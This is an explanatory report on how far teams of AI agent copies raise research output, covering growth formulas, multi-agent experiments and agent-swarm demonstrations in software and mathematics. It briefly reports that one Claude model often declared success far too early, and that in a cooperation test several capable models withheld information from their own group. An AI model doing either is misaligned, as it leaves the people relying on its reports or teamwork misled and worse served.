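Suppose a lab's chips can run 100 experiments a day and each agent can prepare one a day. Going from one agent to 100 raises the number of experiments a hundredfold. Adding another 900 agents doesn't raise it further, though they might help the lab choose better experiments.

A more flexible version lets labor partly make up for scarce compute:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

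R is research output, L is labor and C is compute for experiments, all measured relative to the starting point. The weight a is labor's share, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, labor and compute are complements, and adding labor alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes R = L^a × C^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. In that case, adding labor alone brings diminishing returns but can keep raising output without limit.

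METR puts labor's share between 0.12 and 0.35. With a labor share of a = 0.25 and compute held fixed, 1,000 agents multiply research output by 5.6 under Cobb–Douglas. According to METR, the central estimate in the AI Futures Model is ρ = −0.15, which makes labor and compute slight complements. In that case, 1,000 agents multiply output by 3.2, and the limit as the number of agents grows is 6.8. At ρ = −1 the limit is 1.33, which 1,000 agents nearly reach.

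The model's developers rejected Cobb–Douglas because it implies that infinite compute would bring infinite progress even with no extra researchers. METR uses it anyway, arguing that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over its forecast period, so the choice hardly affects the dates. At a 100-fold change, the two versions do give similar gains, of 3.2 and 2.4.

A real lab also has to run the agents on chips that could be running experiments. If agents do all the labor and Cobb–Douglas holds with a = 0.25, the lab gets the most research by using a quarter of its compute to run them. Beyond that point, each added agent contributes less than the experiments it displaces.

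Labs may be able to ease the constraint of limited experiment compute. The AI Futures Project expects further coding automation to matter less and less as this compute runs short. In its model, the most likely driver of an explosion in AI progress is better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. One of its forecasters adds that a lab with vast amounts of labor could move into research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. The model omits this possibility, so it may underestimate how much extra labor can help.

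### Copies compared with people

The economists built their formula for human researchers, who differ from one another, but copies of one model may have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

An average success rate can hide this issue. Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts across a large set of problems. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem, 1,000 copies would solve about 63% of them. But if it always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the others, 1,000 copies would solve the same problems as one copy.

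When agents pool estimates instead of hunting for a solution, statisticians have a formula for the loss. If the errors of any two agents have correlation r, then N agents supply as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. This is the *effective team size*. At r = 0.1, 1,000 agents are worth 9.9 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than 10.

In other ways, copies are much easier to organize than people. A new instance can start with the same weights (the model's trained numbers) and the same context as the others, and it presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively when research shifts from humans to machines, though the number would still be limited. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a neural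 network is easier to reshape than a brain.

These advantages partly work against each other. An agent that starts with everything its colleagues know also starts with their mistaken assumptions. Copies may therefore do better than people in teams of a hundred, where onboarding and meetings take up much of people's time, but worse than people in teams of a million, where one more identical copy would notice little that the others had missed.

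### Faster copies

Amdahl's law can also show how much speed is worth compared with numbers. If every agent works v times as fast, the speed-up becomes

S = v / (s + (1 − s)/N)

By SemiAnalysis' hardware figures, chips that could run 1,000 slow agents could run only about three that were ten times as fast. On a job that is 5% sequential, the three fast agents would finish 27 times as fast as a single slow agent, while the thousand slow agents would finish 19.6 times as fast. But the fast agents produce only a small fraction as much total output, so the slow agents would be far better for a large pile of unrelated tasks.

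The fast agents lose their lead if much of the sequential part is waiting. If half of it is spent on training runs, which don't go any quicker when agents think faster, the speed-up from three fast agents falls to 17. METR similarly notes that in its own forecast, automation adds a lot of parallel labor that doesn't effectively translate into serial labor, meaning work done one step after another.

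### Naam's case against swarms

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam has argued that copies will not bring about superintelligence because AI's improvement of itself faces diminishing returns at every stage. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. His evidence included OpenAI data showing that researchers' use of AI rose far more than the number of experiments they ran. This left open the possibility that enough copies could make up the difference.

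In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam argues that they probably can't, because adding agents increases speed more than intelligence. This distinction is close to the one between throughput and reach. He finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments show. He compares the forecasts' curves with the experimental ones at 100 agents and then at a billion, where the gap grows to orders of magnitude. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems.

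The comparison at a billion agents is weaker than it looks. Naam scales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. A curve that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents then reaches 2 units at 100 agents and 9 at a billion, while a curve with λ = 0.5 reaches 4.2 and about 14,600. The curves differ about twofold at 100 agents, the scale of an experiment, and about 1,600-fold at a billion, and the choice of curve accounts for nearly all of that larger difference.

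The simple models show the same sensitivity. In this table, the figures for repeated attempts are the number of steps the group has an even chance of completing. The other figures are multiples of what one agent achieves.

| Model | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | A billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, 5% sequential | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Repeated attempts, 90% success per step, no checks along the way | 47 steps | 69 steps | 200 steps |
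| Parallelisation exponent of 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Fixed compute, Cobb–Douglas | 3.2 | 5.6 | 178 |
| Fixed compute, slight complements | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

The two versions with fixed compute differ by less than a third at 100 agents, a gap an experiment could easily miss, but by almost thirtyfold at a billion. This uncertainty also counts against the forecasts that Naam criticizes. Nobody has evidence that λ stays constant up to a billion agents. Trammell calls that kind of extrapolation implausible, although he still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion.

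The curves are also hard to compare because the difficulty of the problems a group can solve may flatten while the research effort it supplies keeps growing. Suppose a single agent gains 10 points on a test each time its token budget grows tenfold. By Ord's estimate, ten agents do as well as one agent with three to five times the tokens, so they gain 5 to 7 points. A thousand agents gain 14 to 21. On a chart of scores this looks like steeply diminishing returns, yet the same thousand agents supply 27 to 125 times the research effort of one. Flat scores are therefore compatible with the exponents that growth models use.

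Some explosion scenarios don't need large gains from copies. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which multiplying a leading lab's research workforce by more than 100,000 speeds up algorithmic progress about tenfold. Ignoring that ideas get harder to find, this requires a λ of only 0.2, well below Ord's estimate.

Naam's argument is strongest if progress in AI depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs that today's models can't make. Then p is close to zero for the steps that matter, and a billion copies would mostly produce more of the research that one copy can already do. If progress comes mainly from many modest improvements, throughput may be enough. Naam considers the question of breakthroughs the harder one. He acknowledges that the data are thin and the returns may change, and he ends with predictions about newly released Anthropic data that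 could prove him wrong.

### The replies

Ord hoped to find a lower λ, which would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but concluded that agents get in each other's way about as much as people do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects returns to improve as developers learn to make agents coordinate. Epoch AI gives a reason to agree in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Developers often assign fixed roles to agents by hand, but Epoch AI expects them to train models to start and coordinate other instances as needed. It also disputes that copies add only speed, citing a system of several Claude agents that outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. That result shows that a team can do better on harder tasks, but not how much a thousandth agent would add, which is what Naam questions.

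Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published both of Naam's essays, raised a different doubt in his introduction to the second. He wasn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so quickly. The formula for repeated attempts supports his doubt. A new model that raises p from 0.0001 to 0.01 helps with a hard problem about as much as running 100 times as many copies of the old one. If p was zero for the old model, only a better model can solve the problem. Naam's limit applies to copies of today's models, so we can't use it to predict when a later model will reach a milestone. But Smith's point also implies that what a "country of geniuses" could achieve would depend mostly on the quality of each genius, and he and Naam agree on this.

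By November the dispute had widened. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth formula, that raises the λ needed for progress to accelerate. Smith counters with a quote from Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics because its results can be checked and many advances come from persistence and from connecting distant fields. Patel points to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If he is right about checking, labs can tell good attempts from bad ones, and repeated attempts will lead to progress. But AI research only partly resembles mathematics, because confirming that an idea works in a large model may take a long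 and expensive training run.

Trammell proposes an experiment that would help to settle how much copies add. Researchers would give groups of agents of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed helps to distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from losses caused by ideas running out. The researchers could then see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

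## Controlled experiments that vary the number of agents

Researchers have already run smaller experiments similar to the one Trammell proposed. They give the same tasks to teams that differ in size or organization and compare the scores. Usually the whole team works on one short task at a time. Such tests can show whether a team solves tasks that a single agent can't, so they are more informative about reach than about throughput.

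### Dividing a fixed budget among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They used five structures:

- *Single agent*: one agent does everything.
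- *Independent*: several agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- *Centralized*: a lead agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, then checks and combines the results.
- *Decentralized*: the agents debate for several rounds until they agree.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator runs the team, but the agents also exchange some messages directly.

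Every structure had the same tools, prompts and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, or about ten minutes of human thought at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Team members had to share this budget, so the experiment tests whether dividing a fixed amount of reasoning among several agents improves results. In practice, a lab that adds agents would normally also add chips to run them.

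The results depended heavily on the task. In this table, the changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (work of a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
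| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's regulatory filings and a third examines its operations, and the orchestrator then combines the findings. A single agent has to do this work in sequence, and in the researchers' example its search was too narrow.

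PlanCraft, by contrast, involves work with almost nothing to divide. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall, in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about the job. This is Amdahl's law with a sequential share close to 1, plus coordination overhead.

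A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Hybrid teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about five times as many tokens in total, presumably because the matched budget didn't include their messages.

In a smaller test with one to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. Centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. They fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. At 100 agents, it gives about 7,700 turns, which would leave less than one token of the reasoning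 budget per turn. Because nobody would run 100 agents on so small a budget, the curve is a poor guide to what they could do with enough tokens, though it is a good argument against splitting a small budget many ways.

### How teams amplify errors

The most quoted numbers from this study are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the agents' transcripts, to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks and no team could have failed 17 times as many. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams amplified errors only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, while centralized teams failed 54%, almost the same as single agents.

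The order of the structures still makes sense, because an orchestrator that reads everyone's work can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. In 8.3% of cases, centralized teams lost track of information they had established, compared with roughly 16–25% for single agents. More communication didn't always help. Hybrid teams misread messages, clashed over who should do what or fell out of sync in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

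The independent teams were also an unusually weak example of agents working separately. Members didn't vote or compare answers, so any member's mistake could go straight into the result. The 17.2 figure therefore shows the risk of pooling unchecked work, and it doesn't apply to independent attempts followed by a reliable test.

### When a single agent already does well

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The number comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 results. In that model, the effect of a larger team on the score is proportional to

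0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. Above that, the model predicts that a larger team does worse.

The exact threshold is unreliable because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for the results coming from only six benchmarks. Higher single-agent scores still went with higher team scores after that correction. The researchers present this as confirmation that returns diminish, but the pattern doesn't show that.

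The rule held in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although each test had only 20 tasks and a typical margin of error of 20 percentage points. But decentralized teams improved on the single agent's score on Workbench, even though that score was already 62.9%. PlanCraft has the largest losses above the threshold, but it is also the most sequential benchmark, so either the high single-agent score or the sequential tasks could explain those losses.

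The pattern is partly arithmetic, because an agent that scores 35% could almost triple its score, while one that scores 90% can improve by at most 11%. We should expect weaker returns at high scores on any test with a maximum. Milestones for collectives are mostly about harder tasks, and these weaker returns don't show whether a team would help the same agent with those.

### Counting the independent agents in a team

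If agents vote, the value of the vote depends on how often they make the same mistakes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured this with the effective team size. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope each contributed less as the group grew.

The formula for effective team size in the previous section follows from the variance of an average. Give each agent a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one, and let v be the variance of one agent's score. If N agents are independent, the variance of their average score is v/N. If every pair has correlation r, each agent's score also varies together with those of the N − 1 others, and the variance rises to

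v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

Setting this equal to v/N_eff, the variance for N_eff independent agents, gives N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r). With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.5, N_eff is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. Another 30 agents would raise it to 1.97, and no number of agents could raise it above 2. In a majority vote on yes-or-no questions where each agent is right 60% of the time, 30 independent agents would be right roughly 87% of the time, but 30 agents with a correlation of 0.5 would be right only about 61% of the time.

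Whether a larger team helps depends on what happens to the correlation as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna write it as r = c × N^(−b), where c sets the overall level and b how quickly correlation falls. This gives three regimes:

- *Hard ceiling* (b = 0): correlation stays the same, and the effective team size never exceeds 1/c.
- *Sublinear growth* (b between 0 and 1): the effective size of a large team grows as N^b. At b = 0.25, it takes 16 times as many agents to double it.
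- *Linear growth* (b of 1 or more): the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### Debate, second thoughts and noise

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested which regime real teams are in by running teams of up to 30 agents, mostly with small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice, and the team's answer was the most common final answer. In the debate condition, agents received one another's answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent received only its own earlier answer, presented as a colleague's. In the noise condition, each agent received answers to unrelated questions.

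They measured effective size mainly by how varied the final answers were. A team that agrees completely has a size of 1, and one that splits evenly between two answers has a size of 2. The results for 30 copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Test | Effective size, debate | Effective size, self-correction | Effective size, noise | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
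| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice, mixed subjects) | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic word problems) | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 31.8% | 31.3% |

Debate made the answers more alike without making them more accurate. On the word problems, teams improved from about 10% to between 26% and 28% whether or not the agents saw one another's work, so the improvement came from taking a second look. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

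Agents did learn from each other. In teams of ten on the word problems, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by about 18 to 1. But the agents tended to move toward the answer that was already most common, which was often wrong on hard questions. After debate, the team of 30 was unanimous on 76% of the science questions, and most of those unanimous answers were wrong (48% of all the science questions).

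Variety alone doesn't help much either. On the word problems, teams that self-corrected had more than three times the effective size of teams that debated but nearly the same accuracy, because most of the variety consisted of different wrong numbers. When the researchers instead measured correlation in whether answers were right or wrong, effective size had a hard ceiling below 2 agents in every condition.

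Some of this correlation arises because all copies tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. But seeing each other's answers also made the agents more alike. When Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for difficulty on MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 with noise.

However, the debates were very restricted. Agents saw at most 120 tokens (about 90 words) of each colleague's answer and had no calculator, web search or way to run code. With such tools, an agent could show that a colleague's answer fails a test instead of only offering another opinion. The experiment is strong evidence against having 30 copies of a small model discuss a multiple-choice question, but much weaker evidence about teams that can check one another's work.

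### Mixing different models

In the same experiment, teams that mixed three model families gave less correlated answers. At 30 agents, mixing raised the effective size from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on the word problems and from 1.15 to 1.27 on the science questions, a gain of less than half an independent agent on each test. The fitted formula gives mixed teams higher ceilings, between 1.8 and 2.9, but the teams of 30 did not reach them. Mixing was the only change the researchers tried that raised the ceiling for debating teams.

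Kim and colleagues found even less benefit from mixing models on web research. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams built entirely from the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams gained about 2 points. Replacing some copies of a clearly better model with weaker models adds variety but also reduces the team's ability. This matters for a "country of geniuses", which would presumably consist of copies of the best model available.

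### Teams that get worse as they grow

Under the formula, adding agents doesn't reduce effective team size if correlation stays the same, although effective size can level off. Some experiments, however, find that larger teams are less accurate than smaller ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had teams of one to eight agents discuss exam questions. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent gave the final answer. As teams grew, accuracy often rose and then fell with models of about 70 billion parameters, and only fell with models of 7 or 8 billion.

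A longer discussion also gives each agent more text to read, which could by itself explain the decline. Li and colleagues therefore padded the shorter discussions with filler so that every team read the same amount. With Qwen2.5-72B on abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four and fell to 65% with eight. Accuracy also rose and then fell in a different setup, where agents could take turns in any order. In that setup, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at 75% in algebra with four or five agents and dropped to 50% with six.

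These curves are based on little data. Each subject had 17 questions, each asked three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The rise is also partly built into the definition, because the researchers claim an inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent or better. A team peak is therefore close to guaranteed, and only the later decline is a finding. The decline had an exception in philosophy, where the Llama model's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered with eight agents.

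NTT Research, the American research arm of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, tested much larger groups. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent only a small piece of a country's flag. The agents then exchanged guesses in pairs. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, the company's own summary, reports that performance rose from 4 agents to a peak at 16, was flat at 32 and declined at 64 and 128.

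Small groups sometimes agreed on the wrong country, while large groups more often split into camps, with at least a quarter of the agents behind each of two countries. Pavlova and Tanaka explain this difference by what the agents happen to see. Suppose that 10% of pieces point clearly to the right country and 3% point clearly to a similar flag. In a group of 16, there is an 81% chance that at least one agent sees a piece that clearly points to the right country and a 39% chance that at least one sees a misleading piece. In a group of 64, the chances are almost 100% and 86%. Agents with seemingly clear evidence rarely change their minds, so both camps persist.

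This explains the splits but not all of the drop in accuracy. In the researchers' mathematical model, if undecided agents only copy their neighbors, larger groups have a larger share of correct agents on average. The model reproduces the peak only when undecided agents are also biased in which answer they accept.

The results also depend on the scoring, which defines accuracy as the average share of agents who end up with the right answer. A group split 60 to 40 in favor of the right country scores 60%, although a majority vote would get it right. Each agent could also remember only eight messages, whether its group had 8 members or 128. The form of communication could make a large difference even when group size stayed the same. Among eight agents who all saw one another's guesses, changing only the instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Shaw therefore describes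 the peak at 16 as specific to the task, model and design, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed groups of agents from their game.

### The cost of structure

An orchestrator reduces the number of communication channels a team needs. If every agent can talk to every other, n agents have n × (n − 1) / 2 possible channels, or 28 for 8 agents and 496 for 32. If each specialist talks only to a coordinator, 32 agents have 31 channels. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) applies this idea to building web applications. Its title comes from a book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people can slow a software project down and proposed organizing programmers like a surgical team.

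They first varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 without such a structure. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and then rose. They call eight the efficient size, but total token use grew with every increase in team size, and this part of the study didn't measure software quality. Dividing a job among more agents should reduce the tokens each one uses even if the team gains nothing. The later rise is more informative because it means agents in large teams each used more tokens despite sharing the work with more agents.

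The researchers then tested their "Surgical Team Model", which has a coordinator and specialists, on five applications. It completed 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents fixed roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better organization and how much from more work. A comparison with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was closer to a fair test because both systems used about 7,400 tokens. The structured team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, but the team took a third longer. With only five applications, that difference in completion could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the structured team, so the experiment doesn't show whether a coordinator raises the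 efficient team size above eight.

### Whether better agents make better teams

Single-instance ability predicts team ability up to a point, and it costs a developer far less to measure. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models scored higher in every team structure, and that in centralized teams the workers' ability mattered more than the orchestrator's. Li and colleagues' results with small models suggest that below some minimum level of ability, additional agents mostly add confusion.

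But a stronger model may gain less from each additional copy. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion-parameter version, the ceiling on effective team size fell on all three tests, for example from about 1.7 to 1.3 on the word problems. Five copies of a reasoning model that scored 87% alone on MMLU-Hard were worth 1.02 independent agents after debate. A low effective team size is partly harmless, because agents that are usually right will usually agree. It is a problem on questions they all get wrong, because more copies can't correct the error.

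Skill at working together is also distinct from skill at the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which eight models had identical instructions to maximize their group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do much worse when they have to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes pairs of coding models that did worse than one model alone.

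These failures may not last. In the revenue test, small incentives to share helped the models that had withheld information, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of those that had struggled with the task itself. If a few lines of instruction can help this much, training for teamwork, which Epoch AI expects developers to pursue, could help considerably more. Solo scores therefore don't reliably predict which models would form the best teams, and later teams may perform differently from today's.

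The experiments differ most from the milestones in the kind of work involved. Most of the models were small or at least a year old by December 2026, and most tasks took minutes. The researchers usually fixed in advance who could talk to whom and when. In a long project, agents could choose how to divide the work, build their own tools, test each part before combining it, and add more copies only where they help. A five-minute exam question is too short for any of that. A team of 30 that performs as well as two independent agents on such a question might match many more on a job with 30 separate parts.

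## Large agent teams on single projects in software and mathematics

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, put teams of 16 to about 10,000 agents to work on single projects, usually for days at a time. The teams wrote a compiler, a web browser and a database, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This work is much closer to the milestones than a five-minute exam question is. But the projects were demonstrations, in which a company chose a task, usually adjusted the setup until it worked, and published the success. A demonstration like this proves that a team can do the task, but it seldom shows whether a smaller team could have done it.

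### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

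The agents coordinated through a shared Git repository, without a leader or direct messages. Git is a program that records changes to files and merges the work of several programmers. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git blocked the later claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged its changes and deleted the file. A new session with an empty context then replaced it and had to work out the state of the project from notes left in the repository by earlier sessions.

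This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler called GCC, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in the small set of files that the new compiler had handled. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files, but the method required a correct compiler that already existed.

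He put most of his effort into tests and feedback of this kind. He also specified parts of the design and assigned some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a system that checked each change against the existing tests.

The compiler still has serious defects. It can't produce the compact 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all optimizations on, it generates less efficient code than GCC with all optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. When he had given the same project to earlier Claude models, Opus 4.5 could write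 a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any large real project. This comparison shows how much more a better model could do, but Carlini reports no trial with a smaller team, so the contribution of the other 15 agents is unknown.

### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started with a single agent. He recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Claude Opus 4.5 lost track of what it was doing, often declared success far too early and got stuck on complex details. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, his setup could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. He judged that one agent would be far too slow to build a complete browser engine, and he wanted to know whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times the useful output.

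Lin first gave the agents equal status and a single shared file for recording who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if 30–47% of the work were sequential. Carlini's agents may have avoided this problem because each task had its own file, so claiming one task didn't hold up agents claiming others. Removing the locks helped Lin's agents only partly. With no agent responsible for the whole project, they avoided the difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

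The arrangement that worked was a tree. A root planner divides the project into tasks and can hand a large area to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Workers each carry out one task on their own copy of the code, without contacting other workers, and then send their planner a report that includes any concerns. Lin also tried an "integrator" agent to approve all changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so he removed it. He let workers submit code with small errors because, when he required every change to be perfect, one typo could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it.

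The final system ran for a week without intervention and wrote over a million lines of code. It peaked at about 2,000 agents, some 300 to a machine, according to Willison's interview with Lin (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). The agents used trillions of tokens, but Cursor has not given a cost. People supplied the official web standards and the instructions, and rewrote the instructions between runs. The agents got feedback from the programming language's strict compiler and from screenshots of the pages the browser rendered. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, with JavaScript switched off. The agents used existing libraries for parts that Lin thought they should have written themselves.

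A programmer irritated by the publicity around the swarm's browser tried to build one with a single agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this produced a solid basic renderer in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. Willison had assumed the job would take a sophisticated team of agents and millions of lines. The comparison isn't controlled, because the programmer steered the agent throughout and the two browsers differ in scope. But a skilled engineer with one agent could do at least some of what the swarm did, and the size of the swarm's code is a poor measure of how much more it achieved.

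### Cursor's database

Cursor's next project included a proper comparison of coordination methods, but not of team sizes. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and describes a redesigned swarm. Planners now record decisions in shared design documents. A neutral agent resolves conflicting changes, and when a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent splits it. Lin gave the old and new swarms the same models and the same four hours to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and no copy of SQLite's tests. Cursor graded their work with a suite of millions of test queries, which the agents didn't know about.

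After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. All the new swarms later reached 100%. The old swarm running Grok 4.5 was having so much trouble that Lin paused it before the two-hour mark. It made changes about 70 times as fast as the new swarm but ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new swarm's whole run. Its planners, unaware of one another, had built three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. With another combination of models, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

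These results support Trammell's idea that the number of researchers who can usefully work together depends on their tools for coordinating. But Lin changed many things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered.

Lin also found that most of the agents didn't need to run a top model. A swarm that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, the quality was similar and the total was $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Kim and colleagues had found that in centralized teams, the workers' ability mattered more than the orchestrator's. Lin's result may differ because his planners made the design decisions and wrote detailed instructions, which may have left less to the workers' judgment. If his result holds more widely, a collective could do a lot of work with a few top models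 as planners and many cheaper models as workers.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that leave many steps for the reader to fill in. To *formalize* the proof is to write out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. In 2024, mathematicians began a project to do this, which they expected to take years.

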